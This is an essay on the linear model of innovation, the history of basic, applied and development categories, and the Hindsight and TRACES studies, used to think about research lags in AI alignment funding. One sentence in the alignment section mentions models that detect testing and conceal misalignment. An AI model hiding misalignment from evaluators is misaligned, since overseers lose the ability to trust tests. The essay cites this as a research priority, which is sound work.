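# The linear model of innovation, its critics, and what they imply for AI alignment research

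## Basic research, applied research and the lag between them

In the linear model of innovation, basic research leads to applied research, applied research to development, and development to products and practices that people use. The model is usually associated with *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the report that Vannevar Bush submitted to the US president in 1945. A large literature disputes the model, but people still rely on it when they estimate how many years a piece of research takes to become useful.

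People who fund AI alignment research have a pressing reason to want such an estimate, because they have to choose between a proposal that might make next year's systems safer and one that might matter in 2045. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a £15 million global fund for this work, with grants of up to £1 million.

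The choice between basic and applied research depends on how much time is left. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend resources on making AI go well, compares three scenarios, in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Strategies that take a long time to produce results are most valuable in the later scenarios. The note's examples are outreach to students and support for junior politicians, but the same reasoning applies to a fifteen-year research project.

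*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that even with a near deadline, people should start work that would take humans decades to make practical, because capable AI systems could later finish it. It added that even a very incomplete theory would help people direct those systems. A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines probably make such work ten times less useful, because deep theory takes time away from the safety of existing systems. Neither writer gave a measured figure for how long theory takes to become useful.

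Medicine has a longer record than alignment research, so it is the obvious place to look for an estimate of the lag. A much-quoted figure is that research takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice, and Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed the studies behind it in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*. They also showed how much the estimated return on research depends on the lag. In one estimate for British cardiovascular research, the health gains alone gave a return of 9% a year with a lag of 17 years, 13% with a lag of 10 years and 6% with a lag of 25 years.

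### Three types of research and development

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook that national statisticians use to count spending on research and development, gives the internationally recognised definitions. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn what underlies the things people observe, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but mainly for a specific practical objective. Experimental development is systematic work that draws on research and practical experience, and produces further knowledge, to make new products or processes or improve existing ones.

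The manual's example from chemistry shows all three. Studying a class of polymerisation reactions under various conditions is basic research. Trying to optimise one of those reactions to produce a polymer with given mechanical properties is applied research. Scaling up the optimised process from the laboratory and working out what to make from the polymer is experimental development. In the manual's computing examples, research on general algorithms for large amounts of real-time data is basic, and research into how spammers operate, aimed at reducing spam, is applied.

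Godin and Lane point out in *Research or Development*, a short history of the categories, that the split between basic and applied research depends on whether the researcher is seeking knowledge or applications, regardless of method or output. Two chemists could run the same reaction under the same conditions, and a statistician would have to ask each of them why before classifying the work.

The manual also allows for mixed intentions by dividing basic research into two kinds. Scientists do pure basic research to advance knowledge, without seeking economic or social benefits. They do oriented basic research because they expect it to provide a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems. Research on energy-saving technologies can be basic if it has no specific use in view, even though everyone involved wants to save energy. The definition excludes only a "particular" use,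 so a researcher can have a practical hope and still do basic research, as long as the hope is general enough. How general it must be is a matter of judgement. In 1997 the political scientist Donald Stokes proposed treating the search for understanding and the concern for use as two separate axes.

The manual's key criterion for telling the types of research apart is the expected use of the results. It suggests asking two questions: how soon the project is likely to lead to results that people can apply, and how broad the range of possible applications is. Distance from application is thus part of the test for calling a project basic, which makes it harder to estimate a separate lag for each type. If a survey finds that basic research takes longer to reach use than applied research, the finding is weaker than it looks, because some of the difference may come from how the projects were classified.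 Classification need not explain all of the difference, since the test concerns the expected delay and the actual delay can be very different.

One can accept these definitions without accepting the linear model. The OECD states that the order of the three types is not meant to suggest that one leads to the next. Experimental development can inform basic research, and basic research can lead directly to new products.

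### What a lag figure needs

A research lag is the time from a piece of research to its first use:

L = (date of first use) − (date of the research)

If a team published a result in 1990 and a hospital first used it in 2007, L is 17 years. An analyst has to say whether L starts when the work began or when the result appeared, because for a project that took five years the choice changes L by five years. L measures calendar time rather than labour, and hiring more people does not always shorten it because some steps have to wait for others.

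A funder can learn something about a type of research from an average of L only if four conditions hold: each piece of research has one type, its start can be dated, its first use can be dated, and the influence runs from the research to the use.

Even in ordinary science, a piece of research does not always fit a single type. Charles Skinner, who worked in the research division of the manufacturer Westinghouse, wrote in 1917 that pure science and applied research were so closely interlinked that nobody could say where one ended and the other began (Godin and Schauz, 2016, *The Changing Identity of Research*). A century later, the OECD concedes in its manual that the types are rarely clearly separated within the organisations that do research. The same staff may do all three types, and a single project, such as the search for a treatment during an epidemic, may be both basic and applied.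 The OECD therefore recommends classifying research project by project and splitting some projects further.

Software makes the splitting harder. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft supplement to the manual, observes that programmers can repair failed code repeatedly, whereas a crashed prototype aircraft is lost, and that this blurs the boundary between an experimental prototype and a product being improved. It cites Amazon, which declined to identify research and development separately in its US financial reports. The company told the regulator that it researches, designs, develops and maintains its products simultaneously, and that any division of the costs would be imprecise.

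The start of a lag is hard to date because research builds on earlier research. Morris and colleagues found 23 papers that measured lags in health research, and the papers counted from very different events: a patent, the synthesis of a chemical, an ethics committee's approval, the registration of a trial, a first publication. This choice can affect the measured lag more than anything else does. Studies of American drugs that counted from clinical testing found a delay of around eight years before marketing approval. A study that went back to the enabling scientific research found an average of 28 years before a drug reached the market, with a range from 11 to 67. One of the 23 papers traced the research behind the electrocardiogram back 306 years. The history of a technology doesn't show where the tracing should stop, so the analyst has to choose a rule.

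The 23 papers also differ on where the lag ends. Some stopped at a clinical guideline, some at marketing approval, some at first use in a human, and some at a highly cited article, which is not a use. Only one measured the lag to implementation in practice. The agreement on 17 years is therefore less impressive than it seems. One estimate of 17 years came from adding together separate studies of different phases. Another came from tracing citations back through four generations of papers on newborn care, which gave lags from 13 years for artificial surfactant to 21 for intravenous feeding. In a third, 17 years was the upper limit of the time from a drug's discovery to its sale. Morris and colleagues suspected that the match might come partly from the records, since citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far and miss longer lags.

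Much research has also not yet had a first use. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a finding by Contopoulos-Ioannidis that only 25% of prominent basic science articles with clear potential for treatment or prevention had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. Where translation did happen, the median time from the discovery to the first highly cited human study was 24 years. That median covers only the successes, because L is undefined for work that nobody ever uses, so a funder who reads it as the waiting time for a typical promising project will be too hopeful. The funder needs to know both the chance that the work will be used at all and the delay.

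The remaining condition is that influence runs from the research to the use. Subtracting one date from another doesn't test this, since it can be done whether or not the earlier event contributed to the later one. In medicine, practice has sometimes run ahead of the evidence. Doctors widely gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine as a preventive treatment for 25 years with no evidence that it was effective, according to a study that Morris and colleagues cite. Interventions can also enter use before guidelines recommend them, in which case a lag measured to the guideline is too long. Influence can also run from use to research, when a problem in use prompts research. The use then comes first, and L, taken literally, is negative.

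Morris and colleagues acknowledged that the route from research to practice is "messy, iterative and complex", but they kept their linear diagram because it showed the steps that most accounts have in common. That is a fair reason to use the diagram to organise a literature review, but a weaker one for applying medicine's average lag to other fields. They themselves warned that the preference for averages "blindfolds" investment decisions by hiding the variation.

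Lags also depend on circumstances. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how a vaccine might go from research to use in 17 months or less, when the usual lag was 17 years. An emergency changes how long people are willing to wait and how much they will spend to shorten the wait, so even a well-measured lag from normal times may not predict the lag in a field under pressure.

### Alignment research and two of its agendas

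The UK AI Security Institute describes the aim of alignment as ensuring that powerful AI systems "reliably act as we intend them to". Its *Our priority research areas* divides the task into two challenges, preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. Testing alone may not settle whether a system is aligned. In an international statement of priorities for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may conceal its misalignment. Researchers have responded to this difficulty with many different research agendas, two of which use very different methods.

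Agent foundations is the mathematical and conceptual study of idealised agents, meant to help align advanced AI. An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, and an idealised agent is one simplified enough to reason about on paper. A researcher might ask how an agent should choose when another agent can predict its choice, or how it can form accurate beliefs about a world that it is part of. The field typically produces definitions, theorems and arguments. Vladimir_Nesov gives agent foundations as a leading example of work that may have no practical use for decades if humans have to do it unaided.

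Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks and how it produces their behaviour. A neural network computes its answers from a very large set of numbers, which a training process adjusts automatically until the answers are good. An engineer who reads through these numbers learns almost nothing about why the network gave a certain answer. An interpretability researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a language model handles a certain concept, then suppress the pattern and see whether the model's answers change. Vladimir_Nesov places interpretability among the kinds of research that more plausibly have short-term applications.

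A funder who wants to apply a lag measured in medicine to these two agendas has to know whether they meet the four conditions. The funder has to decide whether a theorem about idealised agents is basic research if its author proved it in the hope of making future AI safe. For an interpretability method, the funder has to know when the research behind it began and whether its first use would be a published finding about a model, a check before release, or a change to a product. If an AI system one day completes a half-finished theory, that might count as the theory's first use or only as more research. Where a safety technique does work, somebody has to find out whether the understanding came before or after the technique.

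## Bush's 1945 report and the statistics that fixed the three stages

The belief that understanding comes before use is much older than AI research, and its best-known statement dates from the end of the Second World War. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran American war research. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how the government could support science in peacetime. Bush (1945) answered in *Science: The Endless Frontier* that the government should above all fund basic research, mainly in universities.

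Bush defined basic research as research "performed without thought of practical ends". He wrote that it produces general knowledge of nature, which helps with many practical problems but may not completely solve any of them, and that applied research supplies the complete answers. He argued that new products rest on new principles, which come from research "in the purest realms of science". He called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and compared it to a fund of capital that all practical applications have to draw on.

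This claim was about 1945 more than about history in general. Bush wrote that American mechanics in the nineteenth century had greatly advanced technology by building on the discoveries of European scientists. A country could evidently do well then without much basic research of its own. He thought this was no longer possible, because the war had ravaged Europe and new technology depended more than ever on basic knowledge. A nation that relied on others for that knowledge would fall behind in industry and trade, however skilled its mechanics were.

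Bush thought some fraction of basic research was certain to lead to useful discoveries, but that nobody could predict which projects would produce them. He gave no figure for the lag between research and useful results, but he wrote that basic research "ceases to be basic if immediate results are expected on short-term support", and he wanted the government to commit money for five years or longer. On this view, a long lag is partly a matter of definition, as it is under the OECD's test of how soon a project is likely to lead to usable results.

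One of his examples, radar, doesn't fit a chain of results. Many of the leaders in its development had been studying the atomic nucleus before the war. They presumably contributed their training and skill more than any finding about nuclei. An analyst would miss this contribution by tracing the papers behind radar or by measuring the lag between a finding and its use.

Bush also thought that basic research needed protection from practical work. Operating agencies have immediate goals and must show tangible results, so "research will always suffer when put in competition with operations". A more famous version, that "applied research invariably drives out pure", comes from an appendix by one of his advisory committees, not from his own chapters. The committee, chaired by Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University, called this a "perverse law" of research, but added that it holds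 under pressure for immediate results and that deliberate policies can guard against it.

The committee's own spending figures give the law only partial support. Between 1930 and 1940, industrial research grew by 100%, government research by 200%, and research in colleges and universities by 50%. Spending by the endowed research institutes, which did mostly pure research, fell by nearly 15%. Applied research was clearly growing faster, but the figures don't show it driving out other research, except perhaps at the institutes.

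### Public money with little public control

Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia proposed a federal science foundation before Bush did. Mazuzan's *The National Science Foundation*, an official history of the agency that eventually came out of the debate, describes this rival plan. In bills of 1942, 1943 and 1945, Kilgore worked towards a foundation that would support applied as well as basic research, include the social sciences, spread its money across the country and answer to political authority. Bush agreed that federal support should continue after the war but disliked these terms. He manoeuvred to have Roosevelt ask him for a report, partly to counter Kilgore. He also arranged for Senator Warren Magnuson to introduce a bill with Bush's ideas on the day the report came out.

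Bush proposed a National Research Foundation under nine members. The president would choose them from outside the government, and they would appoint the director. The foundation would answer to the president and Congress through audits, reports and budgets, but the universities would keep control of their policy, staff, and the method and scope of their research.

His account of basic research suited this arrangement. If technology draws on basic research, taxpayers have a reason to pay for that research. If nobody can predict which projects will prove useful, politicians have no good basis for choosing between them and may as well let scientists choose. Bush's political purpose doesn't make his account false, but it may help explain why he wrote at length about the value of basic research and said much less about how a discovery becomes a product.

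In 1947 Congress passed a bill along the lines Bush had proposed, but President Truman vetoed it because it left the proposed agency "divorced from control by the people". According to Mazuzan, the long dispute was throughout about how to support science, not whether to. The act Truman signed in May 1950 let the president appoint both the board and the director of the new National Science Foundation (NSF).

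By then other agencies had taken over much of the work that Bush had planned for a single foundation. The Atomic Energy Commission was funding physics, the National Institutes of Health was funding medical research, and the Office of Naval Research was funding a wide range of basic research, much of which had little to do with the navy. Bush had asked for $33.5 million for the first year, but Congress gave the NSF $3.5 million for its first real budget.

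The NSF was therefore a small agency that mainly supported basic research not tied to a particular mission, and it needed a justification. Bush had supplied one by arguing that the practical agencies would use up the fund of knowledge unless somebody replenished it. The Bureau of the Budget wanted the NSF to evaluate other agencies' research programmes, but Alan Waterman, the NSF's first director, resisted and concentrated on academic research and graduate education. He did agree to compile reliable information on American research, which later mattered a great deal for the linear model.

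In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Although the launch was a feat of engineering, people who believed that technology follows from basic research could see the Soviet lead in rockets as a reason to fund more science. The NSF made a case for such funding in *Basic Research: A National Resource*, published the same year. The agency expanded after Sputnik and had to move to new offices in 1958.

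### How three communities built the sequence

Godin (2009), in *The Making of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy*, argues that the linear model owes little to Bush. Bush claimed that basic research leads to applications but did not divide the process into stages or explain how one stage produced the next. In Godin's account, three communities assembled the model between about 1900 and the 1960s, each adding its own term.

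Natural scientists, in universities and in industry, supplied the link from basic to applied research. The physicist Henry Rowland had argued that a science must exist before anyone can apply it. In 1916, J. J. Carty, a vice-president of AT&T, called pure science the seed of future inventions. He wanted universities to carry it out and philanthropists and industry to pay for it. He also held that pure and applied researchers work in exactly the same way and differ only in their motives. Issues in Science and Technology's *The End of the Line* cites the historian Ronald Kline's finding that leading engineering societies also advocated the linear model loudly in the 1920s and 1930s.

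Industrialists, consultants and business schools added development to the model. Companies did little basic research, some applied research and a great deal of development, and their managers wanted a description of industrial work that reflected this. The earliest full sequence that Godin found is the 1928 "research cycle" of Maurice Holland, of the US National Research Council. It had seven steps: pure science research, applied research, invention, industrial research, industrial application, standardisation and mass production. The idea of a "time lag" between discovery and production was therefore part of the model almost from the beginning. Holland told companies that research would shorten this lag, to persuade them to build laboratories.

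Economists extended the sequence to production and to diffusion, the spread of a new product or process through an industry. Rupert Maclaurin, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been secretary of Bowman's committee. In a 1947 article defending Bush's proposed foundation, he divided the process into fundamental research, applied research, engineering development and production engineering. By 1953 his steps were pure science, invention, innovation, finance and acceptance.

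Maclaurin was developing ideas from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who had distinguished an invention from its introduction into the economy. Schumpeter thought that innovation could happen without invention and that an invention need not lead to innovation, but his interpreters turned the distinction into a fixed order. Godin's *In the Shadow of Schumpeter* credits Maclaurin with the theory later called the linear model. Backhouse and Maas think the model helped end Maclaurin's collaboration with historians of science, because economists and historians came to study economic and scientific progress separately.

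### Counting basic research, applied research and development

For a long time nobody had good figures for the separate types of research. When the National Research Council compiled its first directory of industrial laboratories in 1920, it let each company decide what counted as research. A government committee that surveyed federal research in 1938 refused to separate pure from practical work, arguing that the two interact and both lead to practical and fundamental results.

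Bush wanted to show that basic research was falling behind. He counted research in universities and endowed institutes as basic, and research in industry and government as almost entirely applied. By this rough measure, applied research received nearly ten times as much money as basic research in 1940. Bowman's committee estimated the share of pure research within each sector, at 70% for universities and institutes, 15% for government and 5% for industry. This gave a national ratio of applied to pure research of nearly six to one. The committee warned that its figures depended on arbitrary definitions and had a considerable margin of error.

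The word "basic" had also changed its meaning. Godin traces Bush's use of it to the British biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1934 divided research into background, basic, ad hoc and development. Background research had no practical objective consciously in view, while basic research was quite fundamental but had "some distant practical objective". Bush adopted the word but dropped the distant objective. The OECD later revived the older meaning under the name "oriented basic research". People have therefore disagreed about whether basic research can have a practical aim for about as long as they have used the term.

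The three categories that statisticians use today came from a survey for the US military. In the early 1950s the Department of Defense wanted to know which companies could take on research contracts in a war. R. N. Anthony, an accountant at Harvard Business School, asked companies to divide their spending into uncommitted research, applied research and development. The companies reported 8%, 42% and 50%, respectively.

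The NSF adopted Anthony's three categories, renamed the first one basic research, and extended the count to government and universities. It also changed the definitions. Anthony had defined applied research as using existing knowledge to create a new product or process, and development as using it to improve an existing one. The NSF defined applied research as a search for new scientific knowledge with a specific commercial objective, and development as the technical work of turning knowledge into products or processes. Designing an entirely new machine from known science would therefore count as applied research in Anthony's survey but as development in the NSF's.

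Godin describes the results of the two schemes as approximately the same, but by his own figures development made up 50% of industrial research in Anthony's survey and 76.9% in the NSF's survey for 1956. Companies may have changed what they did in those few years, but the new definition probably accounts for much of the difference. The NSF later reported national shares of 9.1% for basic research, 22.6% for applied research and 68.3% for development.

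The NSF also presented the categories as stages, writing in its annual report for 1952 that "the technological sequence consists of basic research, applied research, and development" and that each stage depends on the one before. In 1963 the member countries of the OECD adopted similar categories in the first *Frascati Manual*, and the three categories spread to other countries' official statistics.

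Godin thinks these statistics explain why the model outlasted its critics. Academics attacked it in the 1960s, and the Department of Defense questioned it in a large study, Project Hindsight. But officials had figures for basic research, applied research and development, in that order, and for a long time these were their only numbers on how research was organised. Rival models had many feedback loops and no comparable statistics. Godin compares them to modern artwork and, borrowing a phrase, to a "plate of spaghetti and meatballs". The linear model became what he calls a "social fact", something people take for granted because their institutions use it.

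Godin's explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the model is also very simple, and he says this helped it survive. He gives no example of an equally simple rival that failed for lack of statistics. The categories can also survive without the sequence. The OECD still collects figures for each category but no longer suggests that one leads to the next.

### Edgerton's claim that the model did not exist

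The historian David Edgerton doubts that the linear model was ever a doctrine that statistics could preserve. The central claim of his 2004 chapter *The Linear Model Did Not Exist*, as quoted by Godin, is that the model is "very hard to find anywhere, except in some descriptions" of it. In a later magazine article, Edgerton wrote that no academic would want to be seen advocating anything so vulgar, and that most scholars set themselves against it.

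Edgerton complains that scholars attack a crude version of the model while keeping its main assumption. In his view, historians still exaggerate the importance of academic research because they write mostly about the technologies in which it played a part. They pay less attention to things like corrugated iron, or to the fact that Ford and General Motors were spending more on research and development than any biotechnology or computing company. A passage quoted in the blog post *Linear model of innovation* takes the middle position that the model was once quite influential, but never as strongly upheld as the attacks on it suggest.

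Bush's text partly supports Edgerton. It describes two types of research and one link between them, and Bush did not think the link was automatic. He credited government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops quickly, asked for changes to tax and patent law to encourage industrial research, and noted that some small companies never benefit from basic research.

But in his summary Bush also wrote that the new knowledge needed for health, jobs and defence "can be obtained only through basic scientific research". Bowman's committee added that, given new knowledge and enough trained people, ordinary industrial activity would turn most advances into practical applications. Together, the two statements contain most of what critics later called the linear model, though they don't list its stages.

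Edgerton's claim that the linear model "did not exist" has some support, since people called Maclaurin's theory the linear model only later, according to *In the Shadow of Schumpeter*. But the claim is too strong, because people can hold an idea before it has a settled name. Holland published his seven steps in 1928, and in 1952 the NSF, the agency responsible for basic research, plainly stated the three-stage model. Godin agrees with Edgerton that the model is not in Bush, but replies that it was the standard explanation of innovation from the late 1940s, whatever people called it. He also concedes that few people, including bureaucrats, really believed in it. The model therefore looks more like a scheme that people used in budgets and speeches than a theory they were prepared to defend.

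### Nelson and Arrow on paying for basic research

The early economics of research is a good test of the dispute, because Godin names Richard Nelson among the economists who spread the linear model. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Nelson asked why a market economy would spend too little on basic research. A company will pay for a project only if it expects to gain more than the project costs. Basic research often produces knowledge that is useful in fields far from the company's business, and the company cannot charge everyone who benefits. Some projects will therefore satisfy

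benefit to the company < cost < benefit to society

and these are worth doing even though no company will pay for them. Bush had already asserted that industry would neglect basic research because it is "essentially noncommercial", and Nelson supplied the reasoning.

Kenneth Arrow generalised the argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Research is risky, and companies cannot fully insure themselves against failure. Research also produces information, which costs little to pass on but is hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its worth without seeing it and have no need to pay once they have seen it. Arrow thought basic research was especially unlikely to be rewarded, since its output serves only as an input to other inventive work.

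That last step places basic research upstream of invention, as the linear model does. But the case for public funding needs only the much weaker assumption that some basic research has benefits its sponsor cannot capture. That case would still hold if most inventions owed nothing to recent science, or if practical problems prompted most of the science. Nelson also treated basic and applied research as the ends of a spectrum, with vaguer goals and less certain results towards the basic end. In a 1962 study of the transistor, he described scientists at Bell Laboratories who hoped both to understand semiconductors and to make an amplifier.

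Ballandonne (2018), in *The Old Economics of Science and the Nonlinear Model of Innovation*, concludes that economists of the 1950s and 1960s neither developed nor supported the linear model, contrary to the usual view. That seems right for Nelson's and Arrow's central arguments. Godin may still be right about their influence, because an official who wanted a separate budget for basic research could cite either economist without believing or even mentioning that innovation happens in stages.

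### Using the categories without the doctrine

A funder who only wants to sort proposals into basic and applied has less reason to care whether anyone believed in the linear model. They can reject the sequence and still depend on how other people defined the categories. Bush defined them to argue for a foundation, and Anthony to help the military find contractors. Neither was trying to predict how long research takes to become useful.

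The definitions also changed while the labels stayed much the same. Huxley's definition of "basic" research included a distant practical aim, which Bush's left out. Anthony counted the design of new products as applied research, while the NSF counted it as development. The same work done on the same dates could therefore give quite different lags for "applied research" under Anthony's scheme and the NSF's. Anyone who borrows such a figure has to find out which definition it used.

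The spending figures also cannot establish whether the stages come in the right order, because they record only how much money went to each type of research, not whether one project drew on another. Godin noted in 2009 that official statistics on flows of knowledge between types of research were still being developed. The NSF's figures of 9.1%, 22.6% and 68.3% are equally consistent with a country in which every invention began in a university laboratory and one in which every basic research project began with a problem in a factory.

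## Project Hindsight and TRACES: two studies of the 1960s with opposite answers

Finding out whether a useful technology drew on basic research (research done only to extend knowledge) requires tracing the ideas in the finished technology back to their sources. Two American agencies paid for studies of this kind in the 1960s, and the results seemed to contradict each other. The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight found that almost nothing new in the department's weapons came from recent basic research. The NSF's TRACES found that basic research lay at the origin of every innovation it examined.

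Both studies dated the research as well as counting it, so they also give figures for the lag between research and use.

### How the Hindsight teams traced a weapon

The Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. It wanted to know how much this spending had improved its weapons, and which ways of managing research led to results that people used. Chalmers Sherwin, a deputy director in the department's research office, oversaw the study, called Project Hindsight, and Colonel Raymond Isenson ran it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering issued the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT*, in 1969.

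Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 recent systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They compared each one with older equipment that did roughly the same job, and looked for science or technology that the older equipment lacked. When they found some, they asked the engineer who had used it which document or person it came from. They traced that source back in the same way until they reached the people who had the original idea.

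The teams counted Research or Exploratory Development Events, each of which was the conception of a new idea together with the work that first tested it. A single component could depend on one event or a long chain of them. With about three months for each system, the teams documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search would find. The sampling doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately, and the larger sample contained about 90% of the events in the smaller one, with much the same pattern of costs and funding.

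The teams classified each event as science or technology by its content. Theoretical and experimental studies of natural phenomena counted as science. New materials, devices and manufacturing methods counted as technology, as did measurements of a material's properties that a designer needed. A physicist's measurements of how a metal behaves at high temperature could therefore count as either, depending on who wanted them.

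They also asked what had prompted the scientific work. Directed research started from a stated problem and ended with a report to whoever had posed it, while undirected research started from an observation and ended with a report to other scientists. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded that these definitions were arbitrary and described only the two ends of a spectrum.

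### What the 710 events showed

In *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson reported that better weapons came mostly from the combined effect of many innovations. Only about 10% of these innovations already existed when engineers designed the older system. Five to seven innovations were enough for a much better howitzer, while the step from the first Minuteman missile to the second took about 50.

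Sherwin and Isenson reported that 91% of the 710 events were technology and 9% were science. Undirected science accounted for only 0.3% of the total, or about two events, which is too few to treat the percentage as a statistical result.

The lags therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence. Directed basic research reached weapon systems about nine years after its conception, and the teams could have drawn that figure from as many as about 60 events. Some undirected research took 20 years or more, which shows that such delays happened, but the whole study included only about two undirected events, too few to give a typical lag.

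Recent science seldom gave engineers a fundamentally new way of doing something. The teams found only two cases, the thermal battery and the group of solid-state devices that includes the transistor. More often, scientists explained something that engineers were already using. Radar engineers' trouble extracting information from their signals led to research on the theory of filters and then to far better radars. Noisy torpedo propellers led to studies of cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and then to quieter propellers.

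Much of the research also came late. About 60% of the events behind the second Minuteman missile happened after engineers started developing it. These events have negative lags if the analyst takes the start of development as the date of first use, and short positive lags if the analyst takes the date the missile entered service.

Measuring the lag from an event to the weapon that the team was examining may also overstate the time to the event's first use anywhere. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering believed that more than 80% of the events had contributed to at least three applications outside the study, and some of these applications may have come before that weapon.

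### What Hindsight could not see

The best-known objection to Hindsight is that the teams didn't look back far enough. They generally traced technology to about 1945, and accepted some science from as early as 1935. The Bullpup missile, for example, entered development in 1954, so any science more than 19 years old at that date could not count, however much the missile owed to it.

Much of what the weapons depended on was older than that. Fewer than 16% of the technology events drew on science done after 1935. The rest came from nineteenth-century theory, trial and error, or inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Engineers constantly used Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. Almost anyone would call Maxwell's work basic research, but it contributed no events to the total.

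The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering stated that Hindsight could not support a valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research. Sherwin and Isenson, who led the project, wrote that their results did not cast doubt on the value of such research over 50 years or more. They had found that even highly applied research often took 5 to 10 years to become part of a large system, so they were not surprised that engineers rarely used undirected research within 20 years.

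In most of the systems, events became rarer towards the early edge of the 20-year window. This supports the choice of window, because it suggests that the teams had caught most of the relevant work. But the tracing depended on people's memories and files, which get worse with age, so the teams might have missed many older events.

Basic research also contributed to the weapons in ways that counting events does not capture. Sherwin and Isenson thought that undirected science entered technology mainly through general theories, handbooks, textbooks and university courses. Engineers often relied on reference books that were at least 15 years old. An engineer who learned something from a textbook may not know who discovered it, and is unlikely to name the discoverer to an investigator.

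Training may have mattered even more. The 23 universities that did most of the department's academic research awarded about 25% of American doctorates in the physical sciences and engineering, but about 50% of the contributors with doctorates had studied there. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that these universities may simply have attracted better students. Even so, the figures fit Bush's example of the nuclear physicists who worked on radar.

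In a long attack on the study, Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at the NSF, criticised it for counting every event equally. The event that gave howitzer designers a way to weld aluminium had the same weight as one that led to the transistor. The Hindsight team had already argued that a transistor would be of little value in a missile's computer if the other components were still large and leaky. That is a good argument that a missile needs all its parts, but it doesn't show that each part was equally hard to replace or made an equal difference to other technologies.

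The study also covered only research that people had used. The 0.3% figure is the share of used research that was undirected, whereas a funder would want to know the share of undirected research that gets used, which can be very different. If undirected work had received 0.3% of the money, a 0.3% share of the events would mean it was as productive as the rest. The department sponsored relatively little undirected research. The teams had no comparison group of unused projects because, they explained, failure was hard to define. The Navaho missile, for instance, never entered service but supplied much technology for other weapons.

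### Five civilian innovations

Hindsight worried the National Science Foundation (NSF), which commissioned a study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. The resulting report, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968), covers the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics that early computers used for memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them).

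The TRACES teams also worked backwards from the innovation, but they set no 20-year limit, and their earliest events date from the 1850s. They sorted events into three types. Non-mission research was a search for understanding "without special regard for its application". Mission-oriented research provided information for a specific application before anyone built a prototype. Development and application covered prototypes and engineering design.

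The history of ferrites shows what the longer view added. It starts in 1895 with non-mission research on the chemistry of crystals and continues through work on magnetism, ceramics and telecommunications. This work took place in companies and public institutions in several parts of the world, sometimes with gaps of many years. Events were most frequent in the 1930s, when researchers developed several kinds of ferrite. The history ends in the early 1950s, with the first commercial use in computers. A 20-year window would have included the work of the 1930s but missed the early research on crystals.

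About 70% of all events were non-mission research, which was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation. The National Science Foundation concluded that all five innovations originated in non-mission research. The shares of research already complete at different dates were as follows:

| Years before the innovation | Non-mission research completed | Mission-oriented research completed |
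|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

If the events in the table were spread evenly within each decade, half of the non-mission research was complete about 25 years before the innovation, and half of the mission-oriented research about 15 years before. The difference is only about ten years, and 15% of the non-mission research came in the last decade before the innovation, so the type of research is a poor guide to the lag of any single event.

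### How much the time window explains

The usual explanation for the disagreement is that Hindsight didn't look back far enough. One can roughly test this by cutting off the TRACES figures at 20 years and seeing what remains.

Suppose TRACES had 100 events, 70 of them non-mission. Since 70% of the non-mission events were complete 20 years before the innovation, only 21 would remain inside the window. The number left among the other 30 depends on how many were development work, which usually comes late. If all 30 followed the timing of mission-oriented research, about 19 would remain. If they were all late enough, all 30 would. The share of non-mission research would therefore be between

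21 / (21 + 30) ≈ 41% and 21 / (21 + 19) ≈ 53%

This is well below 70%, so the length of the window matters. But even with a ten-year window, non-mission research would account for at least a quarter of the events, far more than 0.3%, so most of the gap between the two studies must have other causes.

### Different technologies and different labels

One of these causes is the choice of technologies. Hindsight mostly compared a weapon with an earlier weapon of the same kind, and its teams included advances in design and manufacturing made during development. TRACES followed inventions only up to their first appearance. A new kind of machine is more likely to depend on a recent discovery than the next version of an old one is. Both studies could therefore be right even if the first video recorder and an improved torpedo had very different histories.

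A later study supports this explanation. In *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (2006), Lyons, Chait and Long examined a tank, a helicopter and two missiles. They again counted only improvements over the previous system, though they included important management decisions as well as research. Most of their 134 events came from the later stages of research and development, but they warned against concluding that basic research was unimportant. They could have traced the tank's infrared sights back through solid-state physics to the quantum theory of the early twentieth century and found events all along the way. They left this history out because it would have done little to explain how the army developed that particular tank.

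Lyons and colleagues agreed with most of Hindsight's findings about management but rejected its account of science as mainly a source of explanations. They thought basic research directly supplied the foundations of the weapons, usually well before the weapons programme began. They could not settle this with their own event count, because it left out most of those foundations.

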